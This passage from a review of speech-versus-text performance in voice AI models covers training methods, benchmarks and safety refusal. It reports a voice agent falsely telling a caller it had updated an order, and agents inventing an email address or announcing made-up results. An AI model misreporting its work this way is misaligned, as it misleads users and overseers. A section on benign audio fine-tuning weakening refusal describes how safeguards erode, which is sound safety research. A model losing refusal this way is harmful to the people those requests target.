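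The sound still matters because the model has to receive the request before it can refuse it. Foo and Lee tested only some of the ways the audio components might carry a refusal signal. Their harmful and harmless requests also differed in style, because they wrote the harmless ones from templates. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, though it remained far larger than at an early layer.

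At that early layer, harmful and harmless requests could already be told apart almost perfectly, but that difference barely affected the preference for refusing. A model can thus contain the information that a request is harmful before that information has much influence on its reply. Changing the preference also doesn't always change the reply in the same way. Similar changes often altered what Qwen2.5-Omni wrote but never turned a refusal into a harmful answer in DeSTA2.5.

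An inherited refusal mechanism would help explain why many recent models refuse typed and spoken requests at nearly the same rate. It would work on speech only if the speech reaches the later layers in a form close enough to text, which may not be true of every model. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio's internal activity provided a usable refusal signal on text but not on speech. That fits the weak alignment Hsu and colleagues found in this model, but Qwen2-Audio still refused nearly all of VoiceBench's harmful requests, whether typed or spoken.

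Foo and Lee didn't compare refusal rates for typed and spoken requests, so their results can't explain why a particular model refuses less in speech. They also had to leave out LLaMA-Omni, which on VoiceBench refused far less often when requests were spoken rather than typed, because it refused almost none of their spoken requests.

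## How does training widen or narrow the gap?

Training a text model on speech can damage the abilities developers want to carry over to speech. After such training, Xiang and colleagues' models lost an average of 8.79 points of accuracy on text. Using Speech-IFEval, Lu and colleagues found similar damage to instruction following.

Training can narrow the gap by raising the speech score or by lowering the text score, so we need both scores from before and after training to tell whether speech improved. Many studies leave out one of these scores.

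### How much speech training can erase

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model first to transcribe speech, then to read text aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions. They compared three remedies for the forgetting this causes. Experience replay mixes some earlier training data into each new stage, including text exchanges like those Llama was originally trained on. Model merging averages the final weights with those saved at earlier stages. The third remedy reduces the influence of the LoRA adapter, the added weights that hold part of what the model learned from speech.

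The first two columns of the table show average accuracy on three sets of factual questions, which the models answered in text. The last column shows the share of typed IFEval requests for which the model met every constraint. All figures are percentages.

| | Typed questions | Spoken questions | Typed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, before speech training | 70.1 | – | 67.1 |
| No remedy | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
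| Model merging (simple average) | 10.9 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Weaker adapter | 8.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Replay | 62.6 | 33.2 | 47.5 |

Replay, which mixes data from earlier stages into each new training stage, prevented most of the damage, although the model still lost about 20 points on instruction following. At each stage, the sample from each earlier dataset was only 0.5 percent of the size of the new one. Because so little old data helped so much, lost facts are a less likely explanation for the collapse. Much of it may have come from the model no longer answering typed requests in the normal way. The worst drop came when the model learned to read text aloud, which required it to alternate between text and speech tokens.

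The other two remedies got a weak test. The final stage made up 90 percent of the merged model's weighting, and the adapter's strength was reduced only from 16 to 15 or 14. Some layers had also been trained without an adapter, so reducing its strength did not change them.

Replay widened the speech–text gap from 4 points to 29, but the model with no remedy has a small gap only because it can hardly answer anything, spoken or typed.

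### Mixing speech into pretraining

Replay protects old abilities but doesn't directly teach a model to use them on speech. InSerter, which Wang, Xu and colleagues developed along with SpeechInstructBench, is meant to teach this during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

They started with ordinary written text and turned random stretches of at least five words into synthetic speech. In "The museum opens at ten, and the queue is shortest before lunch on weekdays", for example, the words from "the queue" to "lunch" might become audio. The model then has to predict "on weekdays" from a mixture of text and sound. The loss is

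loss = −Σ log p(next text token | all earlier speech and text)

and it covers only the text tokens. The model never has to transcribe the audio, but it can't predict what follows without using its meaning. No one has to write questions and answers for this, so the method works with almost any text. The team made about 300,000 hours of speech in 10,000 voices. This mixed material made up 40 percent of the pretraining data, and another 30 percent was text alone, which should also limit forgetting.

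The model trained with the mixed material met 51.4 percent of the individual constraints in spoken requests from SpeechInstructBench, compared with 31.7 percent for a model trained on the same total amount of data without that material. The gap between speech and text was 1.3 points, down from 23.3. These figures imply that the text score was also lower, at about 52.7 percent compared with 55.0, so roughly nine-tenths of the narrowing came from better results with speech.

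Mixed pretraining alone brought the speech score to 47.4 percent, and the last four points of the gain came from later training in which the model continued passages it had heard. Without mixed pretraining, that later training brought the score to only 39.3 percent, and a form of distillation brought it to 37.6 percent.

### Learning from text answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher receives text and the student receives the same words as speech. At each step, both give a probability to every possible next token, and the training loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

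D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under P.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent. With natural logarithms, D(teacher ‖ student) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the teacher and student gives 0.51, so the order matters. The first version, forward KL, mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. The second, reverse KL, mainly penalises it for giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher.

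Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, used forward KL in a method called SALAD. The teacher is the original backbone with a text passage, and the student is the speech model with the same passage partly in speech:

loss = Σ D(teacher's next token from text ‖ student's next token from speech and text)

They compared distillation with ordinary training, which rewards the model only for predicting the word that actually came next. Public speech recordings cover a narrow range of topics, and more ordinary training on them pushed the model's predictions from speech and text further apart, while distillation brought them closer together. Across the models trained on these recordings, this divergence accounted for 75 percent of the variation in speech accuracy. Forgetting explained little beyond that.

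SALAD first trains a student model to match a teacher model, using about 140,000 hours of recordings. It then trains the student on a small amount of synthetic speech, mostly on topics where its outputs still differ from the teacher's. On six sets of questions, this second step raised the 3-billion-parameter model's speech accuracy from 68.5 to 72.0 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 73.9 to 75.4 percent.

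Both models scored between half a point and one point higher on text than their original backbones. But they still scored 4.9 and 6.8 points lower on speech than on text, and cascades with the same backbones outscored them on speech, at 73.8 and 79.4 percent.

### Training on the model's own replies

SALAD's student learns from passages that someone else wrote, but in use a model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Suppose it hears the train question from the start of this reference and begins its reply with "9:14 plus two hours". If it was trained only on correct replies, its training included no examples of how to continue from a start like that.

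In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply first, and the teacher then assigns a probability to each token. Given the typed question, the teacher assigns a very low probability to the student's wrong answer, "14", and training makes that mistake less likely. Training may also change the student less, because it adjusts replies the student already tends to write. Smaller changes should do less damage to the student's other abilities.

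*CORD* (2026), from a team at Baidu, uses a single model as both teacher and student. The model answers a spoken question, and the loss at each token is the reverse KL between its predictions from speech and from text. These predictions hardly differ at most tokens, and the 20 tokens where they differ most count double. Early tokens also count more because an early error can spoil everything after it, although the correlation between position and divergence was weak (r = −0.14). The model also earns a reward when a judge finds that its answer to the spoken question agrees with its answer to the typed version.

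The team trained two open models on 80,000 maths problems. The average gap between text and speech scores on three tests fell from 15.3 points to 8.9 for Qwen2-Audio, and from 10.9 to 6.0 for Step-Audio 2 mini. Both gaps are measured against the model's text score from before training, so the drop means speech scores improved. But the study doesn't report text scores after training. Because the same model produces both the text and the speech predictions, training might also have brought them closer together by making the text answers worse.

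Only Step-Audio 2 mini improved more on general questions than on maths, which would suggest that it had learned something broader than maths. The team states that both models did, but Qwen2-Audio gained 15.5 points on GSM8K, a maths test, and no more than about two on either set of general questions.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, report both scores for several methods on one model, Qwen3-Omni. Their teacher is a separate text model from the same family. The student answers each question four times from speech and four times from text, and every token in a reply to speech gets the score

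A = log p(token | typed question) − log p(token | spoken question)

where the first probability is the teacher's and the second is the student's, both given the reply so far. A positive score makes the token more likely in future. Averaged over the student's own replies, A is the reverse KL with a minus sign, so raising the average score lowers the divergence. Replies to text get a similar score, with the typed question in both terms.

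The table compares X-OPD with three alternatives trained on the same questions. Fine-tuning uses the dataset's reference answers, and fixed distillation uses answers the text model generated in advance. GKD, an earlier distillation method, uses forward KL here. All scores are out of 100.

| Training | Big Bench Audio, speech | Big Bench Audio, text | Audio MultiChallenge, speech | Audio MultiChallenge, text | VoiceBench, speech | VoiceBench, text |
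|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-Omni) | 85.7 | 92.1 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.5 | 85.3 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| Fixed distillation | 87.1 | 86.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| GKD | 84.3 | 85.4 | 18.1 | 20.8 | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| X-OPD | 93.4 | 96.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 89.3 | 91.2 |

On Big Bench Audio, speech trailed text by 6.4 points before fine-tuning and led by 2.2 points afterward, but nearly four-fifths of that change came from a drop in the text score. X-OPD produced a much better result because both scores rose, although a gap of 3.4 points remained. On VoiceBench, X-OPD made almost no difference.

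X-OPD also harmed other skills less than the alternatives did. On MMAR, a test of reasoning about sounds, music and speech, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 71.3 to 69.3 percent with X-OPD and to about 60 percent with each of the alternatives.

Training on the model's own replies may not explain all of this, because GKD was also designed to train on them, yet it did no better than fixed distillation. The direction of the KL divergence or the details of the training software may also matter.

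Most of the improvement did not require training on speech. When Cao and colleagues trained the model only on typed questions, its speech score on Big Bench Audio still rose to 91.8, which was about four-fifths of the full gain. The model seems to have become better at answering in general, and the training probably also repaired some of the damage from its original speech training.

### Rewarding agreement with text

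TARS, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, doesn't require the student to match the teacher token by token. The model writes four answers to a question from speech and four from text. Each answer earns a reward for choosing the right option and a smaller one for using the right format. An answer to speech can earn two more:

reward = correct + 0.5 × format + internal similarity + answer similarity

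Internal similarity is the cosine similarity, averaged over all layers, between the model's representations while it writes the answer and those for a correct answer produced from text. Answer similarity compares the meaning of the two answers, using vectors from a separate model. Even if all four answers to speech are wrong, some will be closer to the correct text answer than others, so the model can still learn from the differences.

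The method then compares each answer only with other answers to the same form of the question, spoken or typed. If it pooled all eight answers, those to the spoken question would usually score below the average, and training would discourage nearly all of them.

Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap in two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and a Phi model, by training them with reinforcement learning on nearly 10,000 multiple-choice questions. On two other sets of multiple-choice questions, from VoiceBench, Qwen2.5-Omni's speech score rose from 71.3 to 76.8 percent and its text score from 76.2 to 78.6. The Phi model gained 16.6 points with speech and 5.4 with text. Some of these gains may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning also greatly improved spoken maths in Kyutai's Voice of Reason.

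AlignChat takes a simpler approach. It freezes the backbone and trains only the parts in front of it, so training can't damage the text model. With Qwen2.5 as the backbone, it scored 77.6 percent with speech, slightly above TARS, and 77.7 percent with text.

Training on rewards for agreement can also be unstable. *CORD* reports a trial that used only the judge's reward. Qwen2-Audio's score on spoken GSM8K rose from 20.7 to 35.6 percent after 500 training steps, then fell to 19.9 after 1,000. Its score on OpenBookQA fell from 51.2 to 36.5. Adding the token-by-token loss kept training stable for 3,000 steps but raised the GSM8K score only to 36.1, so on that test it mainly prevented the collapse.

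### Changing what the backbone receives

Cui and colleagues take a different approach with TextPro-SLM, which gives the backbone a transcript and one vector for the delivery. To get that vector, they trained Whisper to transcribe a recording and also supplied its internal representation of each word to a second network, which had to rebuild the original sound:

loss = transcription error + reconstruction error

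The second network can rebuild the sound only if the representations preserve how the speaker said each word. TextPro-SLM averages these representations into one vector and places it before the transcript.

The backbone therefore receives almost the same input as it would for a typed request. On six sets of questions, the original backbone scored 79.7 percent using these transcripts. After training only on tasks such as recognising emotion and age, it scored 69.9 percent. The input was the same apart from the added vector, so nearly all of the ten-point loss must have come from training. Also training the model to reproduce the original backbone's answers raised the score to 82.5 percent, close to the original backbone's 83.2 percent on the original text.

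That is a real improvement with speech, because the comparison uses the backbone's fixed text score. The team doesn't report how well the trained model answers typed questions.

The design avoids much of the problem by keeping a transcript, but this leaves it as exposed to recognition errors as a cascade. TextPro-SLM identified a speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent better than Qwen2.5-Omni, averaging 64.8 percent against 58.7 percent. Those are properties of a whole recording, however, and a single averaged vector seems less suited to showing which word the speaker stressed.

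### Harmless recordings can weaken refusal

Developers often fine-tune a released model on their own recordings. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmless recordings affects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on short factual questions from VoiceBench, then gave them 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, spoken in a synthetic voice.

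The table shows the percentage of requests that did not get a harmful answer, before and after fine-tuning on random portions of the questions, so a confused reply would count as safe.

| Model | Before | After a quarter of the data | After half | After three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.3 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 95.4 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.8 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

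Refusal weakened in eight of the nine cases. Kimi-Audio improved slightly with half the data but did far worse with three-quarters, so the outcome may vary a lot from one training run to the next. In the worst case, with one subset of the harmless questions, its refusal rate fell to 12.9 percent.

To compare audio with text, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same questions in each form. They again tested both models with spoken harmful requests. These are the results with a quarter of the data:

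| Model | Before | After audio | After text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.8 | 90.6 | 83.7 |

Training on audio made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while training on text made it safer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, training on text did more damage than training on audio in most of the tests. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' adapters. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's adapter maps audio into a narrow region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse, so training on audio weakens refusal but training on text doesn't. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on with little change, which keeps audio and text closer together, so by their account training on text also disturbs refusal of spoken requests. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways can't establish it.

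The team also found that fine-tuning weakened the signal along the refusal direction in the backbone's later layers. They conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. They base this partly on the encoder having been frozen, but that shows only that the backbone received the same input as before. The measurement is also shaky for Qwen2.5-Omni. To find the refusal direction, they compared requests the original model had refused with ones it had answered, and it had answered only one.

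Their safeguard, a written system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests, offers better evidence. It cut harmful answers to AdvBench to nearly zero, even in the models that fine-tuning had damaged most, so the models must still have been able to tell which requests were harmful. The prompt could also lead models to refuse more harmless requests, as happened when Yang, Chun and colleagues used a prompt that stressed safety. Screening the training data also helped Audio Flamingo 3, but it didn't reliably protect Qwen2.5-Omni.

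These tests used only spoken harmful requests, so they show that refusal weakened but not that a gap opened between speech and text.

### Testing accuracy, instructions and refusal together

Of the methods described here for narrowing the gap, only InSerter has separate speech and text scores for reasoning, instruction following and refusal. Besides its results on instructions, it scored 77.1 percent on spoken OpenBookQA questions and 83.5 percent on typed ones. It refused 97.7 percent of harmful requests when they were spoken and 97.5 percent when they were typed.

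The refusal result is weak evidence about the method, because Qwen2-Audio, the model it started from, already refused nearly all of these requests, whether spoken or typed. InSerter didn't make refusal worse, but it had almost no room to improve it. Wang, Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained model refuses harmless requests.

X-OPD's VoiceBench score also covers all three abilities, but Cao and colleagues report only the average of its seven parts. A ten-point drop in the refusal score would lower that average by just 1.4 points, and small gains on the other parts could offset it.

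## What does the gap mean for people who use voice assistants?

Someone who phones an airline to change a booking needs the agent to make the change, not just hold a pleasant conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice agents complete such tasks. Most of the team work at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. They took 278 retail, airline and telecoms tasks from an existing text benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote the simulated caller's words, a synthesiser spoke them, and the agent could look up and change records in a database. A call passed only if the database ended in the right state and the agent told the caller any information the task required.

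GPT-5, which reasons before acting, completed 85 percent of the tasks in text. Voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio, which had American accents and phone-line compression but no background noise or interruptions. They completed 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

| Percent completed | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | xAI, clean | OpenAI, clean | Google, clean | xAI, realistic | OpenAI, realistic | Google, realistic |
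|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 48 | 71 | 45 | 39 | 45 | 30 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 46 | 48 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 58 | 28 | 20 | 40 | 21 | 18 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 51 | 49 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 26 |

Ray and colleagues conclude that voice agents keep only 30 to 45 percent of text capability in realistic conditions. Their comparison has the same flaw as VERA's, because the text model, GPT-5, is also a stronger reasoner than the voice models. GPT-5 averaged 85 percent, while GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, averaged 54 percent. With clean audio, the best voice agent averaged 51 percent, only 3 points below GPT-4.1. Realistic audio widened that gap to 16 points, which is better evidence that using voice lowers performance.

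Even the 3-point figure comes from averaging large differences that mostly cancel out. xAI's agent scored 28 points lower than GPT-4.1 in retail and 24 points higher in telecom. As with VERA's baselines, comparison with either text model doesn't cleanly measure how much speech lowers performance.

### How a call goes wrong

Two raters examined 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 involved tasks that two text models had completed but most voice agents had failed with clean audio. The other 48 involved tasks that most voice agents had completed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio. The raters blamed the agent for 79 percent of the failures in the first group and 90 percent in the second, and the simulated caller for the rest. These percentages suggest that the test is mostly fair to the agents, but they don't show that speech caused the failures. Of the agents' 77 errors, 29 were mistakes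 of reasoning or execution, 26 were mishearings and 12 were fabrications.

A single misheard letter can still make a whole call fail. The retail agents had to find the caller's account before doing anything else, and they often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. The lookup then failed, and the agent couldn't reach the order the caller wanted to change.

Ray and colleagues publish only one failed call in full. In it, a simulated customer, Mei Patel, called Google's agent from a busy street to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. The agent began by making up an email address, "pat.doe@example.com", and searching for it before she had given one. The search failed, and the agent found her account only after she spelled her name and gave her postcode.

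The agent then offered her a 500-piece puzzle. She said "Yes, please", heard nothing for five seconds, and moved on to her address. The agent never made the exchange. It corrected the house number in her profile from 443 to 445, and she asked it to use the new address for her orders too. It said it had updated one order, but it had not called the tool that makes the change, and it ignored the other order. She thanked it and hung up after three minutes, with one of the four necessary changes made. A real customer might not discover that her orders still had the old address until the parcel went to number 443.

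Even if the agent had heard every word correctly, it could still have failed. The shop's rules lock an order once its contents change, so the agent needed to correct the address before swapping the puzzle, even though the caller had asked for "Jigsaw first".

### What newer agents still get wrong

Sierra's blog post *𝜏-voice* (dated to May by Barres, 2026) reports that the best voice score on its benchmark rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, achieved by xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1 percent for the same model. Part of the difference may be because Sierra keeps its official caller voices private, so outside testers have to make their own.

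By mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1 at 79.9 percent, GPT-Live-1 at 74.5 and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6. All three are far above GPT-4.1's 54 percent in text. Sierra's own leaderboard listed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7 percent on English tasks in October, but that score may come from a newer version of the test, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions. GPT-Live-1 delegates to a text model, so its score is partly a text score.

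Voice assistants still fail many tasks on harder tests. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,825 simulated conversations in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. The best of five systems, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49 percent of its tasks in noisy conditions. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43 percent, and its estimated chance of completing the same task in all three of three attempts was 21 percent.

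The word error rate on spoken credentials, such as account details, was 17.1 percent, which Bhosale and colleagues describe as about one credential in six misheard. The true share may be higher, because a credential with several words is wrong if any one of them is misheard.

How natural a model sounded did not indicate how well it completed tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its smaller "mini" version scored similarly for naturalness, but the mini version completed only 19 percent of tasks.

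Interruptions cause a different kind of loss, because an agent may not finish what it was saying. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user broke in with a question while an agent was reading out a list of five results. Every agent answered the question, but GPT-Live-1 then left out 7 percent of the results, Grok Voice 3.0 40 percent, Gemini 3.8 Live 66 percent and GPT-Realtime-2 80 percent. One likely reason is that an agent generates audio faster than it plays, so it may treat words the user never heard as already delivered. After users changed their requests, Grok and Gemini also sometimes announced made-up results before the real ones had arrived.

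Neither *DUPLEXWORLD* nor *Joi-Bench-Task* has a text condition, so they can't show how much of the trouble is specific to voice. But omissions have different consequences in speech and text, because someone reading a list can scroll back to the items they missed, while a listener may not know that those items exist.

### Advice to someone who is hurt

A voice assistant can also leave out something the user needs but didn't ask for. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same distressed account of a fight over a bottle of perfume. The speaker had started the physical contact, been pushed down the stairs and ended up with a bump on the forehead. Under UK guidance, anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek medical advice, however minor the injury seems.

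The team typed the account into each assistant's text interface and played recordings of it to the voice interface. The table shows how many of 30 replies contained each element, with text first and voice second.

| Element of the reply | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the user to get medical care | 30 → 25 | 30 → 25 | 30 → 21 | 30 → 10 |
| Blaming the other person | 21 → 5 | 29 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 30 → 5 |
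| Telling the user to keep away from them | 3 → 3 | 26 → 1 | 23 → 11 | 21 → 1 |
| Asking if the user is safe or hurt | 23 → 22 | 28 → 8 | 4 → 15 | 0 → 4 |
| Sympathy | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 17 → 22 | 30 → 30 |
| Median length in words | 217 → 76 | 404 → 44 | 118 → 113 | 388 → 42 |

All 120 text replies told the user to get medical care, compared with 81 of the 120 voice replies. The voice replies kept most of the sympathy, and some of their other omissions may be harmless or even welcome, since the user had started the physical fight and the assistant had heard only one side.

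Lee and colleagues argue that short replies don't fully explain the missing advice. Their main evidence is that GPT's replies had almost the same median length in both interfaces. But the length of its voice replies varied widely, with a median of 140 words for those with medical advice and 26 for those without. Its shortest text reply was 95 words long. Very short voice replies could therefore account for most of GPT's drop in medical advice.

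A better argument is that a short reply can still include the advice. When the team sent the recordings to Gemini through its programming interface, the replies had a median of 45 words and all 30 recommended medical care. That comparison is also imperfect, because the programming interface ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the voice app ran Gemini 3.5 Flash. Asking one model for replies of a fixed length, in text and in speech, would settle the question.

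Speech input alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT and Grok also recommended care in every reply when they received the recordings through programming interfaces. Claude's interface didn't accept audio, so it got a transcript and measurements of the voice. Something else about the voice apps probably matters, such as their instructions, their models or an emphasis on quick conversation.

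The study covers one story and only the first reply to it. An assistant that begins by asking whether anyone has looked at the bump may recommend a doctor in its next reply. GPT's replies also came from a version of ChatGPT meant for work tasks, which may behave differently from ordinary chat.

### Who is most exposed?

People who can easily read and type can check a voice assistant by asking again in text or reading a written confirmation. Someone with limited literacy, or an injury that prevents typing, may not be able to do either. *τ-Voice*, *DUPLEXWORLD* and *Joi-Bench-Task* all use synthetic callers, so the argument that these users face extra risk is based on their lack of a fallback, not on measured harm.

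The navigation tasks in *DUPLEXWORLD* come closest to showing what depending on spoken help is like. An agent with a map had to guide a simulated pedestrian to an address by voice, without knowing which way the pedestrian was facing. In noisy conditions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got the pedestrian there in 98 percent of calls, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 40 percent. Most of the failed calls reached the 20-minute time limit.

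Drivers shouldn't fall back on reading a screen, because it takes their eyes off the road. *Joi-Bench-Task* includes in-car scenarios, such as one where a driver with a low battery might want to hear about charging first. Across all its domains, when a user asked to hear one result first, GPT-Live-1 did so in 80 percent of cases, Grok Voice 3.0 in 35 percent and GPT-Realtime-2 in 10 percent. These figures come from only 20 cases per agent, and the audio had no road noise, which would probably make the results worse.

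Children too young to type can reach an assistant only by voice. A voice can reveal that the speaker is a child, which typed text usually doesn't, so voice assistants could in principle protect children better. In *VoxSafeBench*, however, Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in only two-fifths of the cases where it mattered.

There is direct evidence that a caller's accent can affect how well voice agents work, though all of it comes from synthetic voices. In the retail tasks of *τ-Voice*, replacing the American callers with a more varied group lowered task completion by 18 points for xAI's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 1 for Google's. The average loss of 10 points was larger than the loss from noise (4) or from interruptions and other turn-taking (7).

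Accent may not be responsible for all of that. The varied group included a woman in her eighties and a man whose voice was meant to sound far away, while both American callers were middle-aged. xAI's agent also lost less with accents, noise and interruptions together (10 points) than with accents alone, so chance probably affected the results. Bhosale and colleagues found a more basic failure. Under some settings, certain synthetic voices didn't register as speech at all, so a caller with such a voice would get no response.

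### What developers can choose, and what it costs

Developers can build a cascade, use a native speech model, pass hard questions to a text model, or give the model more time to reason. Artificial Analysis publishes figures that show some of the trade-offs. Besides running *τ-Voice*, it has people call two unnamed systems with an everyday task, such as ordering pizza or booking a dental check-up, and pick the one they prefer. Systems that people choose more often get a higher preference score.

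| System | *τ-Voice* | Tasks completed with real people | Preference score | Seconds to first sound | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% | 1074 | 1.18 | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% | 966 | 1.35 | $3.50 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 30.8% | 84.7% | 918 | 1.12 | $3.07 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 39.8% | 89.8% | 920 | 1.14 | $4.14 |
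| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low reasoning | 59.3% | 90.9% | 1037 | 1.24 | $4.47 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium reasoning | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1027 | 1.34 | $5.83 |

Additional reasoning more than doubled Gemini's score on *τ-Voice* and roughly quadrupled its cost. It brought no benefit on the everyday tasks, and people preferred the version without it. For GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning raised accuracy on Big Bench Audio from 71.8 to 96.6 percent but added only nine points on *τ-Voice*. The extra delay looks tiny in the table because the table measures only the time to the first sound, which could be "let me check that". Some systems take much longer to start speaking. StepAudio 3 Realtime, which has the top Big Bench Audio score of 99.7 percent, takes 8.8 seconds.

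Delegation lets a developer improve the reasoning without replacing the voice model. GPT-Live-1 scored 15 points higher on *τ-Voice* when it delegated to Astra than when it delegated to Sol, although Astra also had a higher reasoning setting and each score comes from a single run. The risk is that the conversation and the delegated work get out of sync. When He and colleagues had users withdraw a request partway through, GPT-Live-1 still reported the unwanted result in 12 of 20 cases. When it was running several tasks, it took an average of 34 seconds to announce a finished result, compared with 18 for GPT-Realtime-2. The agents differed in too many other ways to attribute this to delegation.

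A cascade lets a developer reuse a well-tested text model, provided the transcript is right. Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena* reports that ElevenLabs' standard cascade had a completion rate of 90.5 percent with real people, about the same as GPT-Realtime-2. Inworld's cascade had a rate of 69.9 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, so the choice of parts matters.

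A conventional cascade also has to estimate when the user has finished speaking. Waiting longer avoids cutting people off but makes the assistant feel slow (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months*).

Native speech models don't automatically solve this. In *τ-Voice*'s realistic calls, xAI's agent interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns, and Google's agent left about a fifth of turns unanswered. OpenAI's agent answered every turn but also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to someone else in the room.

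Developers who follow users' preferences won't necessarily build reliable systems. In the ranking that includes ElevenLabs' cascade, people's favourite was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting, even though it failed a quarter of its tasks.

### Testing the voice product itself

A good result in text shows how one product behaves with typed requests. The voice product may use a different model, different instructions and shorter replies, and it can also mishear users or be interrupted. Speech can also worsen one behaviour without worsening another. Gemini 3 Pro refused harmful requests at least as often in speech as in text, but it leaked credentials three times as often in speech.

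Even developers who test with speech can misjudge how the app behaves if they test only through the programming interface. In *Not the Same Protector*, none of the 120 replies from four assistants' programming interfaces asked whether the user was safe, compared with 49 of the 120 from their voice apps. Medical advice was more common in the replies from the programming interfaces.

A matched test before release would put the same requests through a series of conditions that change as little as possible at each step:

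| Condition | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Finished text product, typed request | (starting point) |
| Voice product's model, typed request, written reply | A different model and settings |
| Same model, clear recording, written reply | The speech–text gap |
| Finished voice product, same recording, spoken reply | Answering aloud, plus the app's own instructions |
| Finished voice product, real callers with accents, noise and interruptions | Everyday conditions |

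The requests should include reasoning problems, checkable instructions, harmful requests, harmless ones that sound harmful, and requests from people in trouble who don't ask for help. Conversations need to run for several turns so that testers can score advice given late and notice forgotten requests. OpenAI advises developers to score the audio and the task separately, because either can fail without the other. Testers should also compare what the agent claims to have done with the record of what it did, which would have caught the false claim about an address update in Mei Patel's call.

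Names and codes need a separate test. In one such test, from Artificial Analysis, an agent phones a simulated customer to collect a single missing detail, such as an email address or a medication. It passes only if it records the detail exactly in all three audio conditions, two of which are heavily distorted. Sierra's *μ-Bench* uses real voices, from calls that people made on their own phones in five languages, and separates transcription errors that change the meaning from those that don't.

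Rare failures take many trials to rule out. All 30 text replies giving medical advice were correct, but the failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. By the same calculation, a developer would need about 380 replies without a failure to lower that limit to 1 percent. A problem with one accent or age group can be missed in the overall result, so each group would need about that many replies of its own.
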